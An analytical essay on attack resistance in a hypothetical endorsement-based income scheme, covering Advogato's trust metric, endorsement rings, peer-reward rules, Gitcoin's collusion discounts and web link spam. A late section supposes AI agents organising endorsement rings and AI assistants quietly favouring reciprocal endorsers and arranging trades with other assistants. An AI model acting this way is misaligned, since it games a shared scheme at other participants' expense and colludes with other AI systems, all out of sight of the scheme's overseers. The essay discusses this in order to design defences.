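Cleo receives four units, uses one for her own admission and passes on three. Gus takes one of these. The first fake takes the other two, uses one and has one left for the 999 accounts behind it. The metric therefore accepts all seven genuine people and two of the 1,000 fakes. The fakes can endorse each other freely, but each admission uses a unit that only Cleo can supply.

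If Cleo endorses two more fakes directly, four accounts compete for her three units. All four are two steps from Ada, so which one misses out depends on the order in which the program happens to find routes. If it is Gus, Cleo will have let in three fakes, the most she can.

Levien's theorem generalises this. Call genuine people "confused" if they have endorsed at least one fake, and let *C* be the set of confused people. If person *x* has capacity *c* with the subscript *x*, then

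$$\text{fakes accepted} \;\le\; \sum_{x \in C} (c_x - 1)$$

This is because flow can leave the set of genuine accounts only by going to the sink, at one unit for each genuine account accepted, or through a confused person's endorsement of a fake. The total flow equals the number of accounts accepted, so the fakes accepted can't outnumber the units that confused people send them. Each confused person needs one unit for their own admission and can send at most the rest.

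With Advogato's capacities, a confused person could let in up to 49 fakes if they are three steps from the seed, and up to 199 if they are one or two steps away. The seed could let in up to 799.

### Moving confused people closer to the seed

Ruderman, comparing Advogato with PageRank for an algorithms course, noticed that the theorem uses people's capacities *after* the attack. If the effort needed to trick someone is proportional to their capacity, it depends on their capacity *before* the attack. An operator can raise that person's capacity in between by bringing them closer to the seed.

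In Ruderman's example, capacities fall from 400 to 100, 25, 8, 2 and 1 with each further step. The operator tricks one person with a capacity of 400 and 400 people with a capacity of 1, at a total cost of 800. The theorem seems to limit him to 399 fakes. But the person with a capacity of 400 endorses one of the operator's fakes, which then endorses the other 400 people. They are now two steps beyond the first person, so each has a capacity of 25. The limit rises to 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999 fakes.

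Ruderman's blog post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* (2005) concludes that an operator's gain can grow with the square of his spending, because doubling the budget pays for both twice as many cheap people and an expensive person who gives each of them twice the capacity.

Matt Brubeck replied in the comments that Levien's proof leaves open how much control the operator has over confused people. The proof holds if he can only persuade them to endorse fakes, but the attack works if he can make them endorse anyone, including other confused people. The distinction seemed reasonable because an operator can make his own accounts look trustworthy but not other people's. Ruderman answered, and Brubeck agreed, that even if confused people endorse only fakes, the expensive person can endorse a fake that then endorses the cheap people, at no more than four times the cost.

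The 9,999 is only the theorem's new upper limit, though, and Ruderman did not run the metric to see how many fakes it would accept. The expensive person can pass on just 399 units. The other 9,600 would have to reach the cheap people through their other endorsers, who are also far from the seed and have little to pass on. The operator could raise those endorsers' capacities for free by having his fakes endorse them too, but this would not create flow, and the total can never exceed what the seed supplies. The objection shows that the theorem doesn't keep losses in proportion to the cost of an attack. How much an operator would gain in practice depends on how much unused flow the graph contains.

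PageRank avoids this problem because its limit, the factor of 5.67 at the usual damping factor, applies to the scores that confused people had before the attack. Ruderman also considered its assumptions about how hard people are to trick more realistic. Advogato's capacities can fall by a factor of four in one step, but there is little reason to think that someone four steps from the seed is four times as hard to trick as someone five steps away. A web page's PageRank roughly follows how much attention it gets, and popular sites plausibly guard themselves better and charge more for links. A well-endorsed person may also be more careful than others, but an AI agent can write to her just as easily as to anyone else.

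PageRank also gives the same score to any two accounts with the same endorsers, so Gus could not lose out to a fake by chance. The choice of seeds affects PageRank less than it affects Advogato's metric. The only advantage Ruderman saw in Advogato's metric was its yes-or-no result, which suits decisions such as who may post on a front page.

### What happened on the site

Advogato let accepted users post articles and comments and edit project pages. An earlier draft of the thesis, Levien (2002), *Attack resistant trust metrics*, reports on the first 18 months or so. The site had over 1,000 active accounts and very little spam or trolling, which Levien called "strong anecdotal evidence" that the metric worked. The site showed at least that people will certify each other by hand if they get something for it. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because Levien had no similar site without the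 metric for comparison, and permission to post to an audience of programmers was probably not worth much to an attacker.

The metric did not stop people from endorsing an impostor. Someone opened an account called "rms" and claimed to be Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. Ruderman found that by December 2004, 288 users had certified this account as a Master, and the metric also rated it a Master. One of these users was fairly sure it was a fake, but wrote that "whether or not the account is real, RMS himself deserves props".

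This did limited harm on Advogato. All 288 people had endorsed the same account, so its capacity of at most 200 restricted how many other fake accounts its owner could bring in. In a payment scheme, the endorsements would be worth money. If 288 people with average payments in the running example each gave the impostor a tenth of their endorsement, he would collect at least $24,480 a month with a single account.

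Ruderman also describes how certifications drifted from their stated meaning. They were public, which gave users a reason not to certify anyone who would embarrass them, but users also felt pressure to rate friends as Masters. The site also used certifications to choose which diaries to show each reader, which encouraged people to certify interesting writers instead of competent programmers. Aaronson had hoped that a second purpose would keep people honest in a trust network, but on Advogato it gave them another reason to misreport.

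According to one user's review, *Is Advogato Relevant?*, anyone certified as an Apprentice or higher could post straight to the front page, and the quality of posts was unpredictable. Some users complained that the metric let in well-known cranks. The metric was not designed to keep them out, since a crank may be a real developer whom other developers vouch for.

The site nearly closed in 2006, when Willison (2006), in *11th September 2006*, regretted that it was going offline. Steve Rainwater, who ran a robotics site on his own version of the same software, took over Advogato and kept it running until 2016. His version, described in *mod_virgule*, also let an administrator delete accounts. A snapshot from July 2014 in Netzschleuder's *Advogato trust network* (2020) lists 14,008 users and 56,461 certifications. Almost half of the users had neither given nor received one. It is impossible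 to tell from the graph how many of them were spammers and how many were real people who never got involved, and an income scheme would need to know that before paying them $150 a month.

### From admission to payment

Advogato's metric gives every accepted account the same one unit of flow to the sink, so someone with 300 endorsements and someone with one can both be Masters. Advogato assigns its three ranks by running the calculation three times, first with only the Master certifications, then with Journeyer certifications added, and finally with all of them. A scheme could attach a salary to each rank, but it would need another method to set the amounts.

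The flow passing *through* an account is no better a basis for payment. It depends on how many other people need that account to connect them to the seed, which has little to do with the value of its owner's work. There are also often several equally good ways to route the flow, so two people's payments could change even if nobody changed an endorsement.

Paying each account in proportion to the flow that could reach it when considered separately would put no limit on the total paid to fake accounts, which is the problem Stannat and colleagues point out. Levien himself switched to a method similar to PageRank when he wanted graded results, such as how much confidence to place in a song's rating (Levien 2002, *Attack Resistant Trust Metric Metadata HOWTO*).

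RChain, a cooperative developing a blockchain, used Advogato's metric in a bounty system that paid members for programming, translation and other tasks. Connolly (2018), in *Toward a Trust Metric for Authority in the RChain Bounty System*, called the bounty system's results a "success disaster" and proposed the metric as a new way to decide who should have authority. According to RChain's *Trust Ratings* (2018), a master's vote on budgets and rewards had a weight of 7, a journeyer's 3, an apprentice's 1 and an observer's 0. The amount paid was the weighted average of the votes, and RChain's *Task Approval* (2018) required at least three votes from trusted members. If a master proposed $1,000 for a task and three apprentices proposed $200 each, the reward would be $760.

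The metric allocated influence, and people with influence decided the payments. Observers had no vote but could receive rewards if the cooperative had verified their membership. People have to look at every task, which is easier for a cooperative than for a scheme that pays a million people each month. Three colluding masters could also have supplied all the required votes.

HumaneRank could use a flow metric only to decide who gets a restart share, and leave the other payments to PageRank. In the running example, an operator who tricked one person with a capacity of 50 could then get up to 49 fakes admitted. Those fakes would collect $7,350 a month in restart shares, or about $49,000 in total if they endorsed each other. If only seeds received restart shares, a tenth of an average person's endorsement would bring the operator $567.

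Smaller capacities would reduce the loss but also limit how many real people each member could bring in. Each person admitted uses one unit of the seeds' capacity, so 1,000 seeds would need an average capacity of 1,000 to admit a million people. One corrupt seed could then let in 999 fakes, who could together collect about $1 million a month.

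## Real people who trade endorsements, and rules to discount them

If a perfect identity check guaranteed a different living person behind every account in the running example, no operator could run thousands of fake accounts. But friends, relatives and strangers could still agree to endorse each other, and PageRank pays a closed group of real people exactly what it pays a closed group of fakes with the same restart shares and outside endorsements.

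### What a ring earns

If ten average people each endorse a nurse and nobody else, she gets $150 plus ten times $850, or $8,650 a month. Her cousin, whom nobody endorses, gets $150. As long as both endorse outsiders rather than each other, they have $8,800 between them.

Now they endorse only each other, and the ten people carry on as before. The pair is a closed group with *R* = $300 and *A* = $10,000, so it collects

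$$P = \frac{300 + 0.85 \times 10{,}000}{0.15} \approx 58{,}700$$

About $31,600 of this goes to the nurse and $27,000 to her cousin. The extra $49,900 costs everyone else an average of five cents a month, which nobody will notice. The nurse could also trade endorsements with a stranger, whose income would jump from $150 to $27,000 and who should be willing to give most of it back to her.

Rings also work without a popular member. Each member of a closed group that no outsider endorses gets the average payment, as with fakes that receive restart shares. Two people whom no one else endorses can raise their payments from $150 to $1,000 each by endorsing each other, and so can 3,000 such people in a circle where each endorses the next.

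In dollars, the nurse gains more from a ring than unendorsed people do, but only as long as ten outsiders keep endorsing her. Unendorsed people don't depend on outsiders, so they have the most to gain if rings become common. Suppose half the population is unendorsed. That half gets $75 million a month in total, and the other half averages $1,850 each. If the unendorsed people pair up, they get $1,000 each, and the average for everyone else also falls to $1,000. If the rest respond by pairing up too, every person gets exactly $1,000, whatever they have done for anybody. HumaneRank would then amount to a basic income. Someone who mainly wanted that might be content, but a government could send everyone $1,000 without asking them to submit endorsements each month.

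### Dividing a fixed sum impartially

Much of the nurse's gain comes from endorsing her cousin, because this raises her cousin's score and so makes her cousin's endorsement of her count for more. An impartial rule breaks this loop.

Carvalho and Larson (2010), in *Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations*, describe a simple rule of this kind. Each of *n* people divides *M* points among the others. If the sum to be shared is *V*, each point is worth *V*/(*nM*), so everyone controls an equal amount of money and must give it all away. They proved that the rule is strategyproof, which here means that nobody can increase their own share by misreporting. Each person's points all go to others and the total number of points is fixed, so nobody can change how many points they receive or what those points are worth. Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016), in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization,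 Partitioning, and Apportionment*, call a similar rule Dividing a Dollar.

HumaneRank could combine this with a basic income by paying everyone $150 and letting each person direct $850 to others. This is the same as running the PageRank formula for one round, starting from equal payments. In the earlier example with four people, Ada would get $1,000 whether or not she dropped Ben. The scheme would be impartial, but Cleo's endorsement would count for no more than Dan's, so it would lose the feature that made it resemble PageRank.

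| | Both endorse outsiders | Endorse each other, PageRank | Endorse each other, equal slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | $8,650 | $31,600 | $9,500 |
| Cousin | $150 | $27,000 | $1,000 |
| Together | $8,800 | $58,700 | $10,500 |

With equal slices, the pair gains $1,700 instead of $49,900. But two unendorsed people who pair up get $1,000 each, so the scheme can still end up paying everyone the same amount.

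Carvalho and Larson admit that their rule is "extremely susceptible to collusions". It gives people no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, so if someone offers you a dollar for your $850 slice, you are a dollar better off accepting.

This indifference also makes rings less stable. Under PageRank, if one member of an unendorsed pair secretly endorses an outsider instead, his own payment falls from $1,000 to $277.50, so he has good reason to keep the bargain. With equal slices, he would still get $1,000 while his partner dropped to $150, so he could sell the same endorsement to somebody else and keep both benefits. Large PageRank rings have the same weakness. In a circle of 20 unendorsed people, a cheat loses only $39 a month because the other 19 still pass score along to him, so somebody has to check on the members. Small PageRank rings don't need this, but they are easy to spot.

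Carvalho and Larson's second rule is designed to make collusion unprofitable. Each person predicts how the group will evaluate every other member, and their payment depends partly on how accurate those predictions are. Someone who exaggerates a friend's merits makes a worse prediction. The rule is collusion-resistant if the exaggeration costs the liar at least as much as the friend gains, because the two then have no joint gain to split.

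The proof requires so much weight on accuracy that hardly any is left for merit. The formula implies that less than 1/*n* of the largest possible payment can depend on how others rate the recipient. For ten people sharing $10,000, that is under $100 of each person's maximum $1,000. For a million people sharing $1 billion, it is under a tenth of a cent. The rule also leaves part of the money undistributed unless everyone gets the maximum score for both merit and accuracy.

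*A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (Carvalho and Larson, 2011) describes a later version that does distribute the whole sum. It rewards evaluations that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Telling the truth is then a person's best choice if they expect everyone else to be truthful, people start with the same beliefs, and enough of them evaluate each person. But in a national income scheme, hardly any participants would know a given recipient, and members of a ring do not expect each other to be truthful.

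### Why no rule stops every ring

In *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), Olckers and Walsh survey the research on people who compete for a prize and also judge each other. Most of this research concerns impartial rules, which stop individuals from gaining by lying. They conclude that preventing all forms of collusion is "likely impossible". They cite a proof by Noga Alon and colleagues that no rule for picking a fixed number of winners from nominations can both perform well and prevent groups from gaining by lying together.

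That proof concerns prizes, but the same difficulty arises with money. If my endorsement raises your payment by $850 and costs me nothing, we have $850 to share. Charging me $850 would remove that gain but, as with credit networks, would also discourage honest endorsements.

Olckers and Walsh consider partition a partial exception. The scheme divides people into groups and counts only endorsements between groups, so members of the same group can't trade. Splitting the population randomly in half blocks about half of all possible pairs, but an organiser can still pair people from opposite halves. Grouping people by family and workplace blocks the most obvious deals, but it also discards the opinions of those who know a person's work best.

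People manipulate peer evaluations when money is involved. In a field experiment with entrepreneurs in India, reports about peers became much less accurate when they affected who would get a business grant, and people ranked their friends and relatives higher. Employees in another study marked down colleagues competing for the same promotion and tended to inflate the marks of those who weren't. Even so, Olckers and Walsh point out that a somewhat corrupted peer system can still be better than a distant committee, which may know less and cost more.

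Audits and rewards for honesty work best when there is a fact to check, such as whether a household is poor. An endorsement is usually an opinion, and people who trade endorsements can always say they sincerely admire each other. Rewarding agreement can encourage people to guess what others will think. Aziz and colleagues note this problem in a pilot by the US National Science Foundation, in which applicants reviewed rival proposals and earned bonus points if their rankings matched the consensus.

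Equal slices also depend completely on the identity check, because each extra account would bring its owner another $1,000 a month. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) works out what a reward rule would have to do if there were no identity check. The rule uses only the number of claimants, treats them all alike, and must not let anyone gain by posing as two people.

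To prevent that, one share among *n* claimants must be worth at least two shares among *n* + 1. Each share therefore has to halve whenever another claimant appears. From a reward of *R*, the most that the rule can pay out in total is

$$\frac{n}{2^{\,n-1}}\,R$$

If the reward is $1,000, three claimants get $250 each and $250 goes unspent. Ten claimants get just under $2 each, and twenty share a total of about four cents.

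An identity check avoids this shrinkage by giving the scheme more information than the number of claimants. It doesn't help against a ring, because the members really are different people. A formula that tried to pay any cooperating group no more than one person would run into the same problem. The remedies tried in practice therefore aim to reduce a ring's gain, and most of them look for signs of cooperation in the endorsements.

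### Discounting people who support the same recipients

Most of the practical experience comes from Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and similar projects. Sponsors supply a pool of money, and small donors influence how Gitcoin divides it. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposed the original formula, known as quadratic funding. It takes the square root of each person's donation to a project, adds the roots and squares the sum. One person giving $100 produces $100 in funding, while 100 people giving $1 each produce $10,000. The pool covers the difference between the donations and this result, and the payments are scaled down if the pool is too small.

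The formula rewards broad support, so people can gain by arranging to fake it. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, analyses "reciprocal backing". Suppose two people with $100 each split their money evenly between their two projects. If the pool is large enough, each project receives $200, so each person gains $100. If one of them accepts the other's $50 but puts all $100 into their own project, the cheater gains $191 and the partner loses $50. Cheating pays in a single round, but the same projects can return in every round, which gives people a reason to keep their word. In larger groups, the deal can remain profitable even if some members cheat.

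Identity checks don't stop real people from trading endorsements. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) examines a grant programme run by Optimism, a blockchain project, in which voters can't spread their votes across several accounts. Under a square-root voting rule, two voters who each favour a different project can still raise both projects' totals by about 41% if each splits their votes evenly between the two.

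In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, suggested discounting pairs of donors who often support the same projects. The subsidy in quadratic funding is a sum over pairs. If two people give *a* and *b* to the same project, they add 2√(*ab*) to its subsidy. Buterin multiplies this by

$$\frac{M}{M+T}$$

where *T* measures how much the pair gives to the same projects. For each project, it takes the square root of the product of their two donations, and then it adds up the results. *M* is a setting that determines how quickly the discount takes effect.

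If *M* is $100, two strangers who each give $10 to one project, and have nothing else in common, keep 91% of their normal subsidy. If ten colluders each give $10,000 to a fake project that returns the money to them, each of the 45 pairs would add $20,000 without the discount, for a total subsidy of $900,000. The discount reduces this to $198 per pair and about $8,900 in total. A group of *k* colluders can never get more than *k*(*k* − 1)*M*, or $9,000 for ten people, however much they put in.

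The limit grows with the square of the group's size, so it protects much better against ten rich colluders than against thousands of ordinary ones. With the same *M*, 3,000 people who each put $1,000 into a project and later get it back would qualify for about $818 million, before any scaling to fit the pool.

In the discussion below the post, a commenter asked about people who support every climate project because they care strongly about climate change. The discount would shrink their subsidy even though they have not conspired with anyone. Buterin agreed that the formula works against strong, sincere preferences. He argued that this can be good because close-knit groups already have other ways to cooperate, such as social pressure, and need the subsidy less.

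His answer makes sense for a grant programme, which is meant to pay for things people wouldn't otherwise organise. It is less convincing for an income. A small congregation whose members look after each other may well need less help to arrange a summer fair, but that doesn't make their care any less valuable.

HumaneRank could use a similar discount, reducing the joint effect of two people's endorsements when they endorse the same recipients, but a competent organiser could avoid most of it. The organiser could arrange 1,000 ring members in a circle and have each one endorse the people 1, 2, 7, 11, 24, 27, 35, 42, 54 and 56 places ahead. No two members would then share more than one recipient, and no two would endorse each other. An honest team of ten colleagues who all endorse each other would look much more suspicious, because any two of them share eight recipients. If everyone divides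 $850 equally among their recipients and *M* is $100, pairs in the ring keep at least 54% of their joint subsidy, while pairs in the honest team keep 12%.

### Cluster discounts at Gitcoin

Gitcoin's own remedy, described in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025), compares groups of donors instead of individual pairs. The donors to each project form a group, and someone who gives to several projects belongs to several groups, with weights that reflect how they divided their money. To calculate a project's subsidy, the formula takes every pair of groups, adds up the donations from people who belong only to the first, does the same for the second, and multiplies the two sums. If either sum is zero, that pair adds nothing. A project therefore does well if people with otherwise different interests support it.

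Miller and colleagues note that quadratic funding assumes selfish donors, and they prove that it overpays when donors also care about each other's benefit. They model a fake account as a person who cares a great deal about its creator. Friendship and fraud therefore distort the result in the same way, and a rule that discounts one also discounts the other.

Between late 2023 and the study, 32 of 38 rounds used the cluster discount or a blend of it with the old formula, and these rounds distributed about $4 million. The people running a round could choose the formula, so this is a fairly good sign that they preferred it. Miller and colleagues also interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds. Six complained that the old formula had made funding a popularity contest, and all eight thought the cluster discount distributed money better. However, the sample is small, nobody independently measured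 the projects' value, and one of the researchers had worked part-time for Gitcoin on the design.

The main objection, which one volunteer described from experience, was that the discount penalised people who had watched projects deliver round after round and sometimes reached the same conclusions independently. Half the volunteers also worried that people had less reason to take part, because a new donation no longer reliably brought a project more money.

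The first version of the discount was stricter. It took an extra square root of a donation whenever the donor had any connection to the group on the other side. The groups overlapped so much that the extra square root applied to every donation, and the projects ended up with nearly equal amounts. Staff and round managers worried that good projects no longer stood out. This defence against collusion had much the same effect as rings have on PageRank, which they push towards equal payments.

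Another early version put two donors in the same group only if they supported exactly the same set of projects. Gitcoin discarded it because colluders could each give most of their money to their own project and small amounts to a different selection of other projects, which made each donor look unique. With 30 projects, there are more than a billion possible selections.

In *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, Gitcoin forum members Joel_m and umarkhaneth tested the discount against fake accounts, using data from a round with just over 4,000 donors. For each project, they simulated the ten largest donors splitting their donations among up to 100 fake accounts each. In the worst case, 1,000 fake accounts increased a project's share of the funding by only 0.2 percentage points. They tried many kinds of attack but acknowledge that other kinds might work better.

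They also explain why no version of quadratic funding can completely resist such splitting. Suppose nobody can gain by dividing their donations among several accounts. The formula can't distinguish Alice and Bob from two accounts belonging to Charlie, so it can't pay more for their two donations than for one combined donation from Charlie. Repeating this step merges all the donors into one. Since a single donor gets no subsidy, a completely resistant formula would pass on the donations without adding anything.

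In the data Joel_m and umarkhaneth examined, the cluster discount moved about 180,000 DAI (a digital currency worth about a dollar per unit) compared with ordinary quadratic funding and Gitcoin's identity checks. Much of it went from projects that looked dubious to projects that looked legitimate. But one team member had assigned the legitimacy scores, which Joel_m and umarkhaneth call "hand-wavey".

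Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* gives Crypto Babes Club as an example of what the discount is meant to catch. The project had 207 donors who gave similar amounts, used accounts created around the same time, and supported nothing else. These donors were probably fake. But the article also defends discounting genuine donors who fit this pattern, because they would be "really misaligned with the larger community".

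A newly arrived community would look much the same. Its members would join together, know mainly each other, and rarely endorse anyone else. Gitcoin can reasonably decide that its sponsors' money should go to projects with broader appeal. But an income scheme that favored broad appeal in the same way would pay immigrants, members of small religious groups and people in remote villages less because they keep to themselves.

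Gitcoin moved from quadratic funding to cluster matching and then to different methods for different kinds of project, according to *Gitcoin Grants Rounds*. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* concludes that six years of experiments have produced no clearly best method. It reports that limits on pairs of donors reduced the dominance of leading projects by 20–30%.

### Endorsements that nobody can prove

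Ordinary confidentiality, which Bollen and colleagues proposed for their grant scheme, won't stop people from selling endorsements if they can show the buyer a screenshot as proof. The system must prevent sellers from proving whom they endorsed, even if they want to.

MACI, an encrypted voting system, is designed to stop voters from proving to a buyer how they voted. Voters send encrypted votes to a coordinator, who publishes a proof that the count is correct without revealing individual votes. A voter can also secretly replace the key she uses to sign votes. Votes she then signs with the old key don't count, but only the coordinator can tell. She can therefore show a buyer the vote she sent, but not that it counted. Gitcoin used MACI for the privacy projects in its GG24 funding round. According to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, MACI is still so hard to use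 that it suits only medium-sized groups.

Secrecy should work well against rings with equal slices, because members would have no financial reason to keep their promises and nobody could check whether they had. It would help less under PageRank, where the nurse and her cousin would both lose money by breaking their agreement.

The larger problem is that an income scheme has to pay people, so a buyer can tell from her payment whether she got the endorsements she bought. Someone who had no endorsements last month and bought a full one from an average person will receive $1,000 if the seller endorsed her and $150 if not. If she instead bought a tenth of an endorsement from each of ten average people, she expects her income to rise by $850. If it rises by only $765, she knows that one of them cheated, but not which one. To deal with this, she could agree to pay the ten sellers only if the full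 amount arrives, or buy from one person at a time.

The scheme could make this harder by rounding payments, delaying them or adding random amounts. But hiding a full endorsement would require changes of several hundred dollars, which is a lot of uncertainty to impose on someone living on $1,000 a month.

Secrecy also doesn't stop trades between people who trust each other without proof, such as close relatives, or sales in which the seller lets the buyer use their account. And it requires a great deal of trust in the coordinator, who can see every vote.

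### Caps

Most Gitcoin rounds set a maximum share of the pool for any one project and give the excess to the other projects. HumaneRank could similarly cap payments at, say, $10,000 a month. The nurse and her cousin would then collect $20,000 together instead of $58,700.

They could get around the cap by adding eight unendorsed people and having everyone in the group endorse everyone else equally. The nurse would be entitled to about $13,700, and each of the other nine would get about $5,900. Only the nurse would exceed the cap, so the group would still collect about $63,000. The cap would not affect rings of unendorsed people, who get $1,000 each. But it would reduce the income of someone whom thousands of people honestly endorse, even though rewarding such people is much of the point of the scheme.

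The scheme could instead cap the share of a person's endorsement that can go to any one recipient. If the cap were a tenth, everyone would have to endorse at least ten people to use their full endorsement, so two people could no longer form a closed group. But eleven people could, and they would still get $1,000 each by endorsing each other, even if nobody else endorsed them. The cap would also hurt someone whose only supporter is an elderly neighbour she cares for every day. An average neighbour could add at most $85 to her monthly payment, instead of $850.

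### Rings that AI agents organise

All these remedies work best when collusion takes effort. Organising a ring of eleven strangers is probably too much trouble for most people, so without help, most rings would consist of people who already know each other. But AI agents can organise rings for thousands of people at once.

In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2014) studied payments for honest product reviews. They classified collusion by how many people take part, whether they can coordinate different reports, and whether they can pay each other. They designed rewards that resist some combinations, but they consider resistance clearly impossible if everyone colludes and members can pay each other, because the group then acts like a single person. An AI agent makes this kind of collusion easier if it recruits widely, tells each member whom to endorse, and divides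 the proceeds.

Under PageRank, the nurse's full endorsement adds about $7,350 a month to the recipient's payment, so an agent could look for people like her and match them with the highest bidders. An unendorsed person gains $850 a month by joining a ring. An operator who kept a tenth of that from each of 100,000 members would earn $8.5 million a month. With equal slices, a popular person's endorsement is worth no more than anyone else's, so an agent would have less reason to approach the nurse. Recruiting unendorsed people would remain just as profitable.

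People are often bad at cheating, which Olckers and Walsh consider a promising protection, but agents remove that too. In one experiment, researchers encouraged students to manipulate rankings of their peers. Many reversed their honest rankings, which didn't help them and could make them worse off. An agent could work out the best set of endorsements for each member, including an arrangement like the circle of 1,000 that avoids a pairwise discount, and adjust it when the scheme's rules change.

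People may not need a formal ring to trade endorsements. Many would probably let an AI assistant fill in the monthly form. If they asked it to get them as much money as possible, it could favour people who tend to endorse them back, as Ada did when she dropped Ben. Millions of people could end up in small closed groups without agreeing to anything. With equal slices, an assistant would gain nothing by doing this alone, but it could arrange trades with other assistants.

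An operator who organises strangers into a ring risks recruiting an informer. The scheme could run its own agents that pose as willing recruits and reward members who report a ring. Messages and payments would be much better evidence than a suspicious pattern of endorsements, since friends may also endorse each other but rarely pay each other commissions.

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl recommend penalties much larger than the fraud, to allow for the chance that it goes undetected. An unendorsed person in a ring gains $10,200 a year. If the scheme caught one such person in twenty each year, the penalty would have to be over $204,000 for joining to lose money on average, and few people who would otherwise live on $150 a month could pay it. Excluding ring members from the scheme would be easier to enforce, but it would take away the basic income of people who may have nothing else.

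## What happened to links on the web

Search engines have dealt with endorsement rings, fake endorsers and bought endorsements since the late 1990s. The web is the largest endorsement graph anyone has used to allocate something valuable, with pages in place of people and links in place of endorsements. Links help allocate attention, which websites turn into money by selling things or showing ads.

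### When links became worth money

In 1998 links were informative because hardly anyone made them to influence a ranking. Someone with a page about beekeeping linked to other good beekeeping pages because her readers wanted them. Larry Page, Sergey Brin and two colleagues described PageRank that year. They foresaw that people might buy links on important sites, but expected the cost to keep this under control.

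But paying for links makes sense if they bring in more than they cost. *Topical TrustRank* (2006) explains that most searchers look only at the first screen of results, usually ten, so a commercial site had good reason to want to be among them. Website owners found several ways to get there:

- A link farm is a large set of pages made to link to a target, much like a closed group of fake accounts.
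- In a link exchange, the owners of real sites agree to link to each other, which makes them an endorsement ring.
- Comment spammers post links on other people's blogs and message boards, so that a respectable page links to them without its owner having decided anything.
- Some owners simply buy links.

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, describe a subtler method called a honey pot. A spammer publishes something useful, such as a copy of the Unix documentation, with hidden links to his spam pages. Good sites link to the documentation and so pass score on to the spam. AI agents could do the same in HumaneRank. An account that gave hundreds of people real help would earn honest endorsements, even from careful people, and its operator could direct them to his other accounts.

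### TrustRank

TrustRank is a version of PageRank that gives the restart share only to seeds, which here are websites that a person has checked. It relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to spam, though spam pages often link to good ones. Score that starts at good sites should therefore mostly stay among them.

Gyöngyi and colleagues grouped the several billion pages that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003 into 31,003,946 sites. They wanted seed sites from which trust would reach as much of the web as possible, so they ran PageRank with every link reversed. This favours sites that link to many others that also link widely.

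They took the top 25,000 sites from this list and found a lot of spam, partly because spammers had copied an entire human-edited web directory with all its outgoing links. They dropped every site that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. They examined the top 1,250 of these by hand and kept 178 as seeds. A seed had to be free of spam, and an identifiable organisation such as a university, company or government body had to control its content. That control made the site less likely to deteriorate later.

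To test the result, Gyöngyi and his colleagues sorted all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score. The first group contained 86 sites and the last about 5 million. Gyöngyi looked at 50 random sites from each group. He could classify 748 of the 1,000, and 135 of those 748 were spam. They then sorted the sites by TrustRank and divided them into groups of the same sizes as the PageRank groups.

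Almost 20% of the sites in the second PageRank group were spam, rising to 50% in the ninth and tenth. The top five TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam. Under TrustRank, spam sites from the second PageRank group fell seven groups on average, while most reputable sites stayed in roughly the same group.

TrustRank did less well further down its ranking. If a search engine had accepted only the top ten TrustRank groups, 14% of the accepted sites in the sample would have been spam, and 45% of the good sites would have been left out. About 43% of all sites had no incoming links, and TrustRank gave them a score of zero unless they were seeds. Gyöngyi and colleagues did not think this mattered much, since such sites appear low in search results anyway, but in an income scheme their equivalents would be people living on $150 a month.

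The same sample shows roughly what spammers would have earned if PageRank had paid cash. Since each group held 5% of the total score, the fraction of spam in the sample estimates the fraction of the total score that went to spam. That fraction is 13.5% if none of the unclassified sites were spam, and 18% if they were spam at the same rate as the rest. In the running example, spammers would have received $135 million to $180 million a month.

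The TrustRank results warrant some caution. Gyöngyi judged the test sites himself, after watching search company specialists at work, and the paper acknowledges the risk of bias. He could not evaluate 43 sites, mostly East Asian ones without English translations. People choosing human seeds could similarly overlook communities whose language they don't read. More importantly, the crawl dates from before TrustRank existed, so no spammer had tried to get links from sites near the seeds.

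TrustRank also had only one seed for every 174,000 sites. At the same ratio, the running example would have about six seeds, and one corrupt seed could earn a closed group of fakes about $142 million a month.

### Google's countermeasures

Google's *Preventing comment spam* (January 2005) introduced "nofollow", a label in a link's code that marks it as one that search engines should give no credit. Blog software would add the label automatically to every link that a reader posted. MSN Search and Yahoo supported the idea. The label removed the reward for comment spam without counting against the linked site.

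Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, was optimistic, but he also reported the writer Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would carry on in the hope of finding an undefended site. Pilgrim was right. Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn't save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* reports that in 2019 Google closed the comments on its own blog for website owners because most of them were off-topic or spam. Posting comments costs so little that a spammer can profit even if nearly all of them fail. The same could happen with requests for endorsements in HumaneRank. Even if HumaneRank disregarded most of the endorsements that AI agents obtained, its participants would still get the requests.

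Nofollow also discarded honest recommendations from commenters. According to Search Engine Journal, Google started using some nofollow links again in 2019 because the information from other links had become poor.

Google lets websites sell links as advertising if they carry nofollow or a similar label, but it penalises bought links that pass on score. The best-known case is from February 2011, when the New York Times reported that the well-known department store J.C. Penney had been the top result for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding" for months, including the Christmas season. Thousands of links on unrelated websites pointed to its pages. Google's software had failed to stop this campaign, which the newspaper uncovered. Google then demoted the store by hand, and within two hours it dropped from first to 71st place for "Samsonite carry on luggage". J.C. Penney denied knowing about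 the links and fired its search consultants.

The denial points to a problem with penalties of this kind. If suspicious links lower a site's rank, a competitor can buy such links to hurt it. An AI agent could do the same to someone in HumaneRank by having obviously fake accounts endorse her. The scheme could ignore suspicious endorsements, as search engines did with nofollow links, instead of punishing the recipient, but then an operator would lose nothing by trying again.

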